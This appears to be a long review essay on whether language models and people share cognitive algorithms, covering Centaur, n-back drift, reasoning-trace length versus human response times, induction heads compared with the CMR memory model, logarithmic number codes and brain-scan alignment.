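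By so broad a description, people in a laboratory also do only one task, following instructions and pressing keys. A common output format doesn't prove that the same process produces every answer. But the argument is right that all the matches have a common cause, and this matters for the evidence. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to agree with people in every experiment. For the experiments in its training set, this resembles the invented case in which the 160th match adds nothing to the first.

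In Newell's plan, a researcher fixes a theory's mechanisms and then tests the theory on a new experiment, where it may fail. If a small memory store explains why people forget lists, the same store must also be large enough for them to understand a sentence. Each new experiment constrains the theory further. Adding an experiment to Centaur's training set does the opposite, because it gives the model something else to learn.

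The experiments that Binz and colleagues kept out of training come closer to Newell's plan, since Centaur's parameters were fixed before it was tested on them. Their value as evidence depends on how different they are from the training set. The magic carpet task is the spaceship task with a new story, and choosing among three slot machines is not far from choosing between two. Logical reasoning is further from the training set, and Centaur still improved on Llama there, though its score of 1.65 means it gave people's answers a typical probability of only 19%.

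Matches also need to come from experiments where rival explanations predict different results. A hundred experiments in which people usually repeat their last choice can't distinguish a model that learns from rewards from one that copies the last choice. One experiment that suddenly swaps the rewards can, if researchers look at the trials after the swap and let the model make its own choices. Ten such experiments on different abilities would be better evidence of a shared algorithm than high average scores on 160 experiments.

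The same reasoning applies to the power law of practice. If researchers trained Centaur on records of people practising a task, it would learn to reproduce whatever curve those people had followed, whether a power function, an exponential or a series of steps. It might reproduce Hick's law and the Stroop effect in the same way, in which case all three matches would result from one kind of training.

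The matches count for more in Christie and colleagues' account of neural decoding, because it derives those three laws from one set of assumptions without training on people's choices. But they knew the laws in advance, so the agreement is less surprising than it looks. It would count for much more if the same assumptions, with the same settings, also predicted how practice changes how long people take to choose among two, four and eight options, and if a rival such as Logan's racing memories predicted something different.

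## Were the model and the person doing the same task?

Centaur recalled 256 digits, but it could look back at them in its prompt, while a person has to hold such a list in mind. We can infer how a model works by comparing its score with a person's only if the test makes comparable demands on both, whether the scores match or differ.

### What a system knows and what it does

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim". The same speaker may get lost in "The nurse that the doctor that the patient thanked hired resigned", which follows familiar rules but overloads memory. Someone who has never learned Mandarin, by contrast, fails to understand it because they lack the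 knowledge.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines. Networks that recognise most photographs sometimes make errors that look absurd to people, and researchers had taken these errors as proof of deep differences. Firestone compares the networks to babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity but stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. The babies probably know that things fall and lack the motor control to show it.

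Firestone draws on several experiments to show how researchers can compare people and machines more fairly. One way is to give the machine a human limit. Slight changes to an image can make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon. When researchers designed such changes to fool networks that processed images through a simulated retina, the altered images also fooled people, at least at a glance. Researchers can also give people a machine's limit. A network that has to choose from a fixed list of labels may call a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle, and people who had to choose from such labels agreed with the network more often than they would have by chance.

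In other cases, the model and the person need different materials. People's ability to recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph drops sharply when the patch is below a critical size, whereas networks seemed to get worse gradually. But the experimenters had selected the patches by testing people. When patches were selected by testing networks, the networks' performance also dropped sharply.

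Fairer tests can also confirm a difference. Nine image networks performed at or barely above chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not reliably above chance after a million. Firestone considers this a real difference for networks of that design, because limited eyesight, restricted labels and unsuitable materials could not explain it.

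### When test conditions create a difference

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a case from grammar. In "The dogs that the boy near the gates feeds are loud", the verb "are" has to agree with "dogs" despite the nouns in between. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult nested sentences like this better than language models did. Lampinen replied in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

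The examples may have taught the models an ability they had lacked, but people's training could have done the same for them, so the original comparison still doesn't show that people are better at nesting. The new scores also don't show that models and people handle nesting in the same way.

The n-back memory test is a clearer case because the errors show what went wrong. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, gave eight models sequences of 24 letters. After each letter, the model had to name the letter one, two or three steps back and say whether the two letters matched. The table shows how often four of the models named the right letter.

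| Model | One back | Two back | Three back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

When Hu and Lewis asked the Qwen model for the letter two back, it nearly always gave the letter one back. We would say that a person who did this had misunderstood the instructions. The model still could not give two correct answers in a row after ten short practice sequences with corrections. Its scores, which on their own suggest that it remembers only the last letter, are therefore weak evidence about its memory.

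### When test conditions create a likeness

The same experiment also explains a misleading similarity between GPT-3.5 and people. Gong and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5's accuracy fell sharply as the task went from one step back to three, and concluded that the model, like people, had a working memory capacity of about three items. Hu and Lewis found that models in the middle of the range, including GPT-3.5, tended to begin with the right task and drift to another. When asked for the letter two back, the Gemma model gave it at first, but by halfway through the sequence it more often gave the letter one back.

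The model's own mistakes seem to have caused the drift. The model reads its earlier answers before giving the next one, so a few wrong answers work like examples of a different task. When Hu and Lewis filled in the early answers with one-back responses, the model became more likely to continue giving them. Human scores fall because people can hold and update only a few items at once. Both scores fall, but at least part of the model's decline has a different cause.

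Hu and Lewis do not claim that drift explains all of the decline. Even the Llama model got worse as the distance grew, and at ten steps back it named the right letter 57% of the time. That may be a real limit on retrieval, but it is far beyond three items. Accuracy at ten steps back also rose to 72% when the prompt worked up to the task through easier versions.

Accuracy alone cannot show whether failures come from drift or a small memory. The type of error may not be enough either, because people also respond to letters in the wrong position. A better test would be to correct the record after every mistake. This should help a model that drifts because of its own errors, but do little for a person who can't hold enough letters.

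### Human-centred bias

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are much readier to doubt a language model's successes than its failures. They define competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, because it may seem odd to say that a model "knows" something. They also describe two biases that favour people.

Auxiliary oversight is the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability. Hu and Frank tested whether models were sensitive to grammar by asking which of two sentences was better English, such as "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The models often did better when Hu and Frank skipped the question and compared the probabilities the models gave to each sentence. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from following it. A model may also fail a problem because it has too little room to work, and solve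 the same problem when it can write out more steps.

The other bias is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it succeeds by a method people don't use. Millière and Rathkopf propose that researchers start from human abilities, then revise their account of the ability as they alternate between behavioural tests and studies of the model's internal workings.

They consider the objection that people are the right standard, since human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. They reply that human thought can guide the search without being a requirement. If the definition of an ability includes its physical parts, a computer cannot have it, and no experiment could show otherwise.

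The reply is convincing on whether a model is competent, but the objection is stronger on whether the model and a person share a computational principle. Suppose a network can add any two numbers by a method no person uses. Denying that it can add would be chauvinistic, but it does not add the way people do.

It can also be hard to decide which of a task's demands are irrelevant to the ability being tested. Language models did well on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did poorly without running code. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible, since people must also keep count but can look back at the alphabet.

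If a model's defenders can always blame its failures on another side demand, no failure will count against it. Researchers can avoid this by naming the demand in advance and removing it. Here, they could supply each letter's position and see whether the gap closes.

### What stands for response time?

The power law of practice is about time, but the time a language model takes depends on its hardware. For reasoning models, a possible substitute is the length of the reasoning trace, measured in tokens. The trace is the intermediate text these models write before they reply, which developers train them to do largely by rewarding correct answers.

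De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and the model DeepSeek-R1 the same problems, of seven types ranging from arithmetic to puzzles in which the solver infers how one coloured grid turns into another. Problems that took people longer also drew longer traces from the model. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report the correlations as 0.57 on average within a type of problem and 0.97 across types. A correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in human times within a type. The 0.97 is based on only seven points, which differ so widely in difficulty that many measures of effort would put them in much the same order.

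Some of that agreement could come from reading, because long problems take people longer and may also lead to longer traces. Arthur (2026) controlled for question length in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. In that study, 120 people answered 160 questions between them. For each question, they read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two explanations fitted better. Question length and response time had a correlation of 0.67. After controlling for question length, the correlations between trace length and human response time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models.

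DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, reached 0.20 when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, reached 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant. Arthur's results are therefore evidence of a modest match between trace length and human time, but not that training for reasoning produces it.

Hu and Wang tried to change the match by setting two models to low, medium and high reasoning effort. The correlations hardly changed, but neither did the length of the traces, particularly in arithmetic. Hu and Wang had noted that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting did not affect length. Their comparison of easier and harder arithmetic problems, such as sums without and with carrying, is more useful. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people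 when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model's traces showed a similar difference.

### Does the trace record the work?

A trace may be a poor record of the computation that produces the answer. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal state can contain information about the answer before the trace begins, and that the trace can leave out what determined the answer. Hu argued earlier that traces might be scaffolding, text that helps the model continue without describing its computation. Vankov and colleagues found that raising one model's effort setting barely changed its accuracy in five of six tasks.

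De Varda accepts part of this. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, he thinks the real computation probably happens in an abstract space, because traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is correct. But the length of a trace could still track a problem's difficulty, much as people's solution times do even when they can't explain their reasoning. De Varda and colleagues have also defended the match as a fact about how effort depends on the problem, without claiming that models and people share an algorithm.

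Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data on the grid puzzles, which included 4,091 human attempts at 400 puzzles. Models again wrote longer traces for puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed traces were longer than their successful ones. Some people seem to give up early on puzzles they can't solve, while models keep writing.

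Each model tried each puzzle only once, which makes the comparison uneven. The difference between successful and failed traces on the same puzzle is therefore a difference between models, and a weak model that tends to write long traces could produce it. The pattern also varied by task. On a test of relational reasoning, successful traces were longer than failed ones when Wang analysed the models separately from people.

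Sometimes even the agreement across problems disappears. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, gave five language models questions that Italian speakers had answered in an earlier study, about which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real one, or which of two real words was closer to an invented one. The number of reasoning tokens the models used was not consistently related to how difficult people found the questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the way the models split words into tokens may be part of the reason. GPT-4o, for example, splits the invented word "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", which gives it few of the clues that an Italian reader finds in groups of letters. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes another exception, in which DeepSeek-R1 used far more tokens to square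 a number than to add numbers and square the result.

### Speed and errors in practice

These studies compare different problems, while the power law of practice applies to a person repeating one kind of problem. Human practice curves usually show how fast people give answers they can already get right, whereas most learning curves for networks show errors or loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Speed and error curves can have different shapes even in a single learner.

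Psychologists often model a choice as noisy evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold, as it does in the Stroop network. If v is the average speed at which evidence builds towards the right answer and a is the amount required, then, with the noise set to a standard size,

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2av))

average time = (a/v)·(e^(2av) − 1) / (e^(2av) + 1)

Suppose a is 1 and practice raises v in proportion to the number of trials, so that v reaches 1 after ten trials.

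| Trials | Error rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.9% | 0.762 |
| 20 | 1.8% | 0.482 |
| 40 | 0.03% | 0.250 |
| 80 | under 0.001% | 0.125 |

Response time eventually follows a power function of practice with an exponent of −1, while errors fall exponentially. The learner gets twice as fast between 40 and 80 trials, when errors are already too rare to measure. If errors fell as a power function instead, v would grow only with the logarithm of practice, and response time would eventually fall more slowly than any power function. So under this model, a network whose errors follow a power law does not match people whose response times follow one.

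People can also trade accuracy for speed, but a network scored only on its errors has no such trade-off. With v at 2, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 cuts the average time from 0.48 to 0.19 and raises the error rate from 1.8% to 11.9%. Someone who becomes less cautious during an experiment will therefore respond faster and seem to learn faster than they do.

The horizontal axes also differ. A person's first trial usually comes after instructions and a lifetime of related experience, whereas a network may start from random connections. In many studies of how error falls with training data, each point is a separate network trained from scratch, so the curve doesn't show one learner improving.

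Some comparisons are still valid despite these differences. The Stroop network has its own measure of time, so researchers can compare its speed with human speed if they accept the linking hypothesis. They can also compare network errors with human errors in tasks that people initially get wrong, as Rubruck and colleagues did with pictures of bugs. Such matches concern how people acquire a skill and are not evidence for or against a law about response time. Comparing the order of conditions is safer than comparing the shape of a curve. If one training schedule leads to fewer errors than another in both people and networks, the result does not depend on converting errors into seconds.

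Researchers could test the power law of practice more directly by measuring the length of a model's reasoning traces. They could have a reasoning model solve 50 problems of one kind in a single session, with its earlier solutions still in the prompt, and fit power and exponential curves to the trace lengths. A second group of sessions, with unrelated problems in the prompt, would show whether traces shorten merely because the prompt gets longer.

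The researchers would also need to measure trace length only on correct answers. Suppose failed traces are twice as long as successful ones, roughly what Wang found on average for the grid puzzles, and the model's error rate falls from 40% to zero. The average trace would shrink by 29%, even if the traces for correct answers got no shorter.

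## Do the internal workings match?

A person and a model can do the same task under fair conditions, produce the same curve, and still use different algorithms. The most direct way to find out is to look inside the model. Researchers can seldom do this with people, but they can record every number in a network, change any of them and run it again. They can therefore turn a match in behaviour into a test of a shared algorithm, in four steps:

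1. State the human algorithm precisely enough to say what it stores and what it does with it.
2. Work out what the model's internal states would look like if it ran that algorithm.
3. Find those states in the model.
4. Alter or remove them, and check that the human-like regularity changes as the algorithm implies, and that equally large changes elsewhere in the model don't have the same effect.

The last step matters because a model can contain information that doesn't affect its answers. Similarly, a kettle's light shows whether the water is heating, but the water still boils if the bulb is removed.

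Logan's theory of racing memories shows how the steps would apply to the power law of practice. A model that learned as the theory describes would contain a separate record of each practice trial. In the simplified version with an exponent of −1, deleting ten of twenty records should double the average response time from a tenth of a second to a fifth, the same as after ten trials. The Stroop network fails at the third step because it keeps no such records.

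### Free recall and induction heads

Researchers have gone furthest with this kind of test on memory for lists. In a free-recall experiment, people study words one at a time and then say them back in any order. After someone recalls a word, the next one they recall tends to be one they studied close to it, and more often a later word than an earlier one. The lag is the number of places between the two words in the study list. If the list is boat, lamp, goat, pear, drum, and someone recalls goat and then drum, the lag is +2. For each lag, psychologists divide the number of times people made a jump of that size by the number of times they could have made it. Plotted against lag, this rate is highest at +1 and falls off gradually on both sides.

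The context maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, is an influential explanation of this curve. It proposes that the mind keeps a running context, a fading blend of recent words, and links each word to the context in which it arrived. The context changes with every word:

new context = ρ × old context + β × input from the current word

Here β sets how fast the context drifts, and ρ keeps its overall size constant. With β at 0.7, the latest word has a weight of 0.70 in the context, the word before it 0.50, and the one before that 0.36. Recalling a word brings back part of its old context, which resembles the contexts of its neighbours, so CMR tends to recall those neighbours next. Words that came later in the list have an advantage because only their contexts include the recalled word. If β is 1, the context holds only the latest word and CMR recalls the list strictly in order.

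In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), Ji-An, Benna and colleagues compared CMR with induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that assigns weights to earlier tokens and copies information from them, and an induction head is one that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "light cat table water" and later "light cat", the induction head gives most of its weight to "table", which followed "cat" the first time, and makes "table" a more probable next token. Two heads in sequence can do this, and Ji-An and colleagues rewrote CMR's equations in much the same form.

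| Step | CMR | Pair of attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The word just recalled | The current token |
| First look-up | The context linked to that word | The position where the token appeared before |
| Second look-up | Words linked to similar contexts | The token at the next position |

The correspondence is not exact. CMR updates its context one word at a time, whereas a transformer gives all tokens their position codes at once. Transformers can also build induction heads by first labelling each position with the token before it, a method less like CMR's.

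To look for CMR-like heads, Ji-An and colleagues gave language models a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how much weight each head gave earlier tokens at each lag. They then adjusted four settings of CMR, including the drift rates, to fit its curve to each head's as closely as possible. They call the remaining mean squared error the "CMR distance". Across 12 models, the 20 strongest induction heads had an average distance of 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of settings. The best-fitting drift rates were also in a similar range to those fitted to human recall.

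The small distances are less impressive than the drift rates. A bell curve is a weak alternative because it is symmetrical about its peak, and the heads' curves are not. CMR is also flexible enough to fit patterns that people don't show. With β at 1 it reproduces a list in perfect order, and Ji-An and colleagues found that it also fits heads that mostly give weight to the earlier copy of the same token, which would mean saying the same word again.

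For the fourth step, Ji-An and colleagues ablated (removed) the 10% of heads with the smallest CMR distance and, in a separate run, the same number of random heads. They measured how much the models' predictions improved between the 50th and the 500th token of 2,000 ordinary texts. In most models, removing the CMR-like heads reduced this improvement more than removing random ones. The CMR-like heads evidently help a model use what it has just read, but the experiment did not measure whether the recall curve changed. Ji-An and colleagues also caution that other heads may compensate for the missing ones, and that the CMR-like heads might matter for reasons unrelated to their similarity to CMR.

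Later studies measured the curve itself. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 and tracked how their attention heads developed. The heads' attention weights came to fall off gradually after the matching token but not before it, whereas human recall falls off in both directions. The models' output strongly favoured the token that had followed the matching one, and this preference disappeared when the researchers removed the induction heads.

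*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt listed 500 common words in random order, then repeated the middle word. A model that spread its probability evenly over the list would give each word 0.002. With one induction head removed, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral gave a probability of 0.043 to the word that had followed the repeated word in the list (lag +1). That probability fell to 0.014 with the strongest 100 induction heads removed, but rose to 0.069 when 100 other heads were removed instead. This suggests that the strongest induction heads help produce the regularity.

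But the models' pattern differed from the human one. People are most likely to jump to the next word (+1), and second most likely to jump back to the previous one (−1). The models had a single spike at +1, or in one case at the repeated word itself, and were close to flat elsewhere, though Llama was nearly flat throughout. Bajaj and colleagues call the spike a transformer-specific phenomenon. That seems right, but nobody had asked the models to recall words in any order, so part of the difference may come from the task. When ten worked examples showed Llama how to repeat a 14-letter list in order, it followed each letter with the correct next one 98% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 28% without its 50 strongest induction heads, and to 90% without 50 other heads.

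Ablation shows that induction heads help to produce ordered recall, but CMR predicts more specifically that slower context drift should spread recall more widely on both sides of the last word recalled. Researchers could test this by widening the range of lags to which the heads give weight and checking whether the model's output widens to match.

### Number codes in language models

People compare two numbers faster when they are farther apart (the distance effect) and, at a given distance, when they are smaller (the size effect). For example, comparing 1 with 2 takes less time than comparing 8 with 9. A common explanation of both effects is that people place numbers on a logarithmically compressed mental line, where the gap between 1 and 2 is ln 2, or 0.69, and the gap between 8 and 9 is only 0.12. If a language model compares numbers in the same way, the distances between its internal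 codes for them should follow the differences between their logarithms.

In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) extracted the internal codes for the numbers 1 to 9 from four language models as they processed sentences about counting, arithmetic and order. They used the similarity of two codes as a stand-in for the time a person would take to compare the numbers. The codes showed clear distance effects, and similarity also depended on the ratio of the two numbers, as people's comparison times do. The size effect was less reliable, and in a model trained on mathematics it appeared in only some tasks. The numbers' positions relative to one another stayed nearly constant across tasks. In the mathematics model, the direction separating odd from even numbers was almost at right angles to the direction representing size. These findings do not show how the models use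 the codes.

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) added behavioural tests and interventions, and registered the hypotheses before collecting data. The study tested Llama and Mistral models on 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, and on durations and lengths. At Llama's best layers, logarithmic spacing explained 83% to 88% of the variation in the distances between number codes, while equal spacing explained 14% to 32%. Logarithmic spacing also fit better in every layer tested for durations and lengths.

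The models' behaviour did not follow from their internal codes. Cacioli asked them questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. Llama could tell two quantities apart when they differed by about 20%, a threshold in the human range. Mistral had the same kind of code but not the human-like threshold. Both models performed at chance when comparing durations or lengths, even though they had logarithmic codes for them.

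Cacioli then looked for the direction in each layer's activity along which the logarithm of a number increases, pushed the activity along it, and measured how far the model's choice shifted. In early layers, this push had 4.1 times the effect of a push in a random direction, but in later layers, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, it had only 1.2 times the effect. The most human-like code therefore seems to contribute little to the answer. However, a push along a straight line would miss a code that later layers use in a more complicated way. The direction is also hard to estimate, because each layer has 4,096 dimensions and the direction was fitted to only 26 numbers.

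The text a model learns from may explain why it develops such a code even if it doesn't use the code to compare numbers. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in a collection of web pages and found that their frequency fell as a power function of their size, with an exponent of 0.77. According to the theory of efficient coding, a system with limited capacity should give more of it to the values it meets most often, and with frequencies like these the result is close to a logarithmic scale. Models and people would then resemble each other because they face the same problem, not because they use the same algorithm. Confirming this would require training models on text in which large numbers are as common as small ones and seeing whether the spacing evens out.

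### Predicting brain scans

Brain recordings seem to offer a way to look inside people as well. In the usual method, people read or listen to language in a scanner, and a model processes the same words. Researchers predict the activity at each point in the brain from a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, fitting the weights on some of the scans and testing the predictions on the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured activity is the model's brain score. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies comparing models with brain recordings and found that 22 used this method.

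A model can score well without processing the input as a person does, because both receive the same input. Suppose a brain region is more active during longer sentences, and sentence length also affects a model's activations. A weighted sum of those activations will then predict the region's activity, even if the region and the model have nothing else in common. Orr and colleagues raised this objection to Centaur's results with brain scans.

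Feghhi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found that this happens with a widely used set of scans. Sentence length and position in the passage explained everything that untrained language models could predict. Those two features and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of a trained model's score. Earlier researchers had often fitted models on some sentences and tested them on neighbouring ones, which also inflated the scores. Scans taken close together resemble each other, so with this split a feature that recorded only closeness in time beat the language models.

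Parra (2025) defends the scores in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, which compares 19 language models with scans from the same collection. The scans came from six people who had read 243 sentences. The results held up after Parra compressed each scan from about 200,000 values to 50, so they were not a by-product of having so many values to fit. Removing the models' information about word order cut some scores by as much as 0.4. Three similar networks trained on proteins instead of text showed no alignment.

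The protein networks show that a transformer needs experience of language to score well. They don't show that it processes language as people do, because a network that wasn't trained on English also lacks the word meanings that Feghhi and colleagues found so important. The loss of word order is more relevant, but it also puts a network in a state it wasn't trained for, which could lower its score for other reasons. The best score, 0.65, is a correlation of about 0.21 that Parra divided by 0.32, the estimated ceiling imposed by noise in the scans.

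It is also unclear whether larger models align better with the brain. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports convergence between models and brains as models improve, but they also describe a study in which Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. After controlling for the number of dimensions available to the fit, Lin and colleagues found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Other work in the review found that some alignment remains after controlling for individual words and for how well a model predicts the next word. This remaining alignment is the most interesting part of the evidence, but it is much smaller than the headline scores.

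Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, similarly think that brain scores show that language models capture dimensions relevant to human language processing, but that stronger claims about mechanism need behavioural, causal, biological and timing evidence. Timing is especially hard to study with functional magnetic resonance imaging, the method behind most of these scans. It measures changes in blood flow, which lag behind brain activity by several seconds, while people read several words a second. It therefore can't easily show the order in which the brain carries out the steps of an algorithm.

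### Incomplete accounts on both sides

The four-step test assumes that researchers can interpret the model's internal workings, but so far they can interpret only parts of large models, such as induction heads. Shah and colleagues also point out that layers and attention heads don't correspond neatly to psychological concepts such as working memory. Failing to find the human algorithm in a model is therefore weak evidence that it isn't there, since it may be spread across parts that nobody has examined together.

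The test also requires knowing the human algorithm, and psychologists often don't. For example, people may represent numbers on a logarithmic line, or on an evenly spaced line with less precision for larger numbers. Both accounts predict that comparing 50 with 60 is as hard as comparing 10 with 12. The two gaps are both 0.18 on the logarithmic line, while on the evenly spaced line the first gap is five times as wide but the imprecision is also five times as large. Psychologists have defended both accounts, and whether Cacioli's logarithmic codes count as human-like depends on which one is right. The explanation for the power law of practice is even less settled. Chunking, racing memories and shrinking errors have all been proposed, and it is unclear whether the law holds for individuals.

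Ji-An and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same uncertainty. They suggest that the two kinds of induction circuit could be new hypotheses about human memory, alongside CMR. A model can be useful in this way even if it works differently from people, as long as psychologists test the hypotheses on people.

### Comparing models from the outside

When researchers can't read a model's internal workings, they can still change its design or training and see whether the regularity still appears. If it appears in every design trained on the same material, and disappears when the material changes, it probably comes from the problem. If it appears in only one design, something about that design matters, as with the transformers that learned a rule when feed-forward and recurrent networks did not.

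People who study a list remember the beginning and the end best, effects known as primacy and recency, and language models show something similar with long prompts. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained models from scratch on lists of 64 items and varied what they had to recall. Models that had to recall the whole list in any order tended to start from the beginning. Models that had to recall only the last few items did better on those nearest the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks remembered the middle worst. Recency therefore followed from what the training demanded, which fits Anderson and Schooler's view that memory reflects what people need to recall.

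Primacy depended on the design as well. A recurrent network, which reads a list in order, also started from the first item. T5, a transformer that reads the list in both directions at once, was equally likely to start from any item. This suggests that taking in a list in order, as people do, contributes to primacy. But T5 differs from the other models in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

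Comparing designs can also show that different internal parts produce the same regularity. An earlier study, *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025), compared four transformers with three state-space or recurrent models, which mainly carry a running summary forward instead of looking back at every token. All seven favoured the token that had followed the repeated word. In the transformers, this preference depended largely on induction heads. Two of the other three models have no attention heads, and in those two the preference weakened when the researchers removed the 5% to 10% of internal channels most involved in it. The two groups may still share an algorithm, finding the earlier match and copying what came next, but they carry it out with different parts.

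Number effects also appear across network designs. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) reports that the distance, size and ratio effects emerge during training in ResNet-50, a network that processes images. Because a network can acquire these effects without learning from human writing, it is less likely that language models show them only because they copied them from people.

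Researchers can also add a human limitation to a model and see whether its behaviour becomes more human. They can do this even with commercial models whose internal states are private. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits, while every model repeated 20 without error. Telling the models to imitate someone with a limited memory made little difference on most tasks. The researchers then made each model condense what it had seen into at most four labelled notes and answer from those notes alone. They chose four because psychologists think people can hold about four chunks in mind.

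The models' scores became much more like people's, especially on the short-term memory tasks. On the digit task, one small model's similarity to the human scores rose by 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. But the models did not always forget the same things as people. With four notes, a model's total score falls to the human range, but people seem to lose information in some other way.
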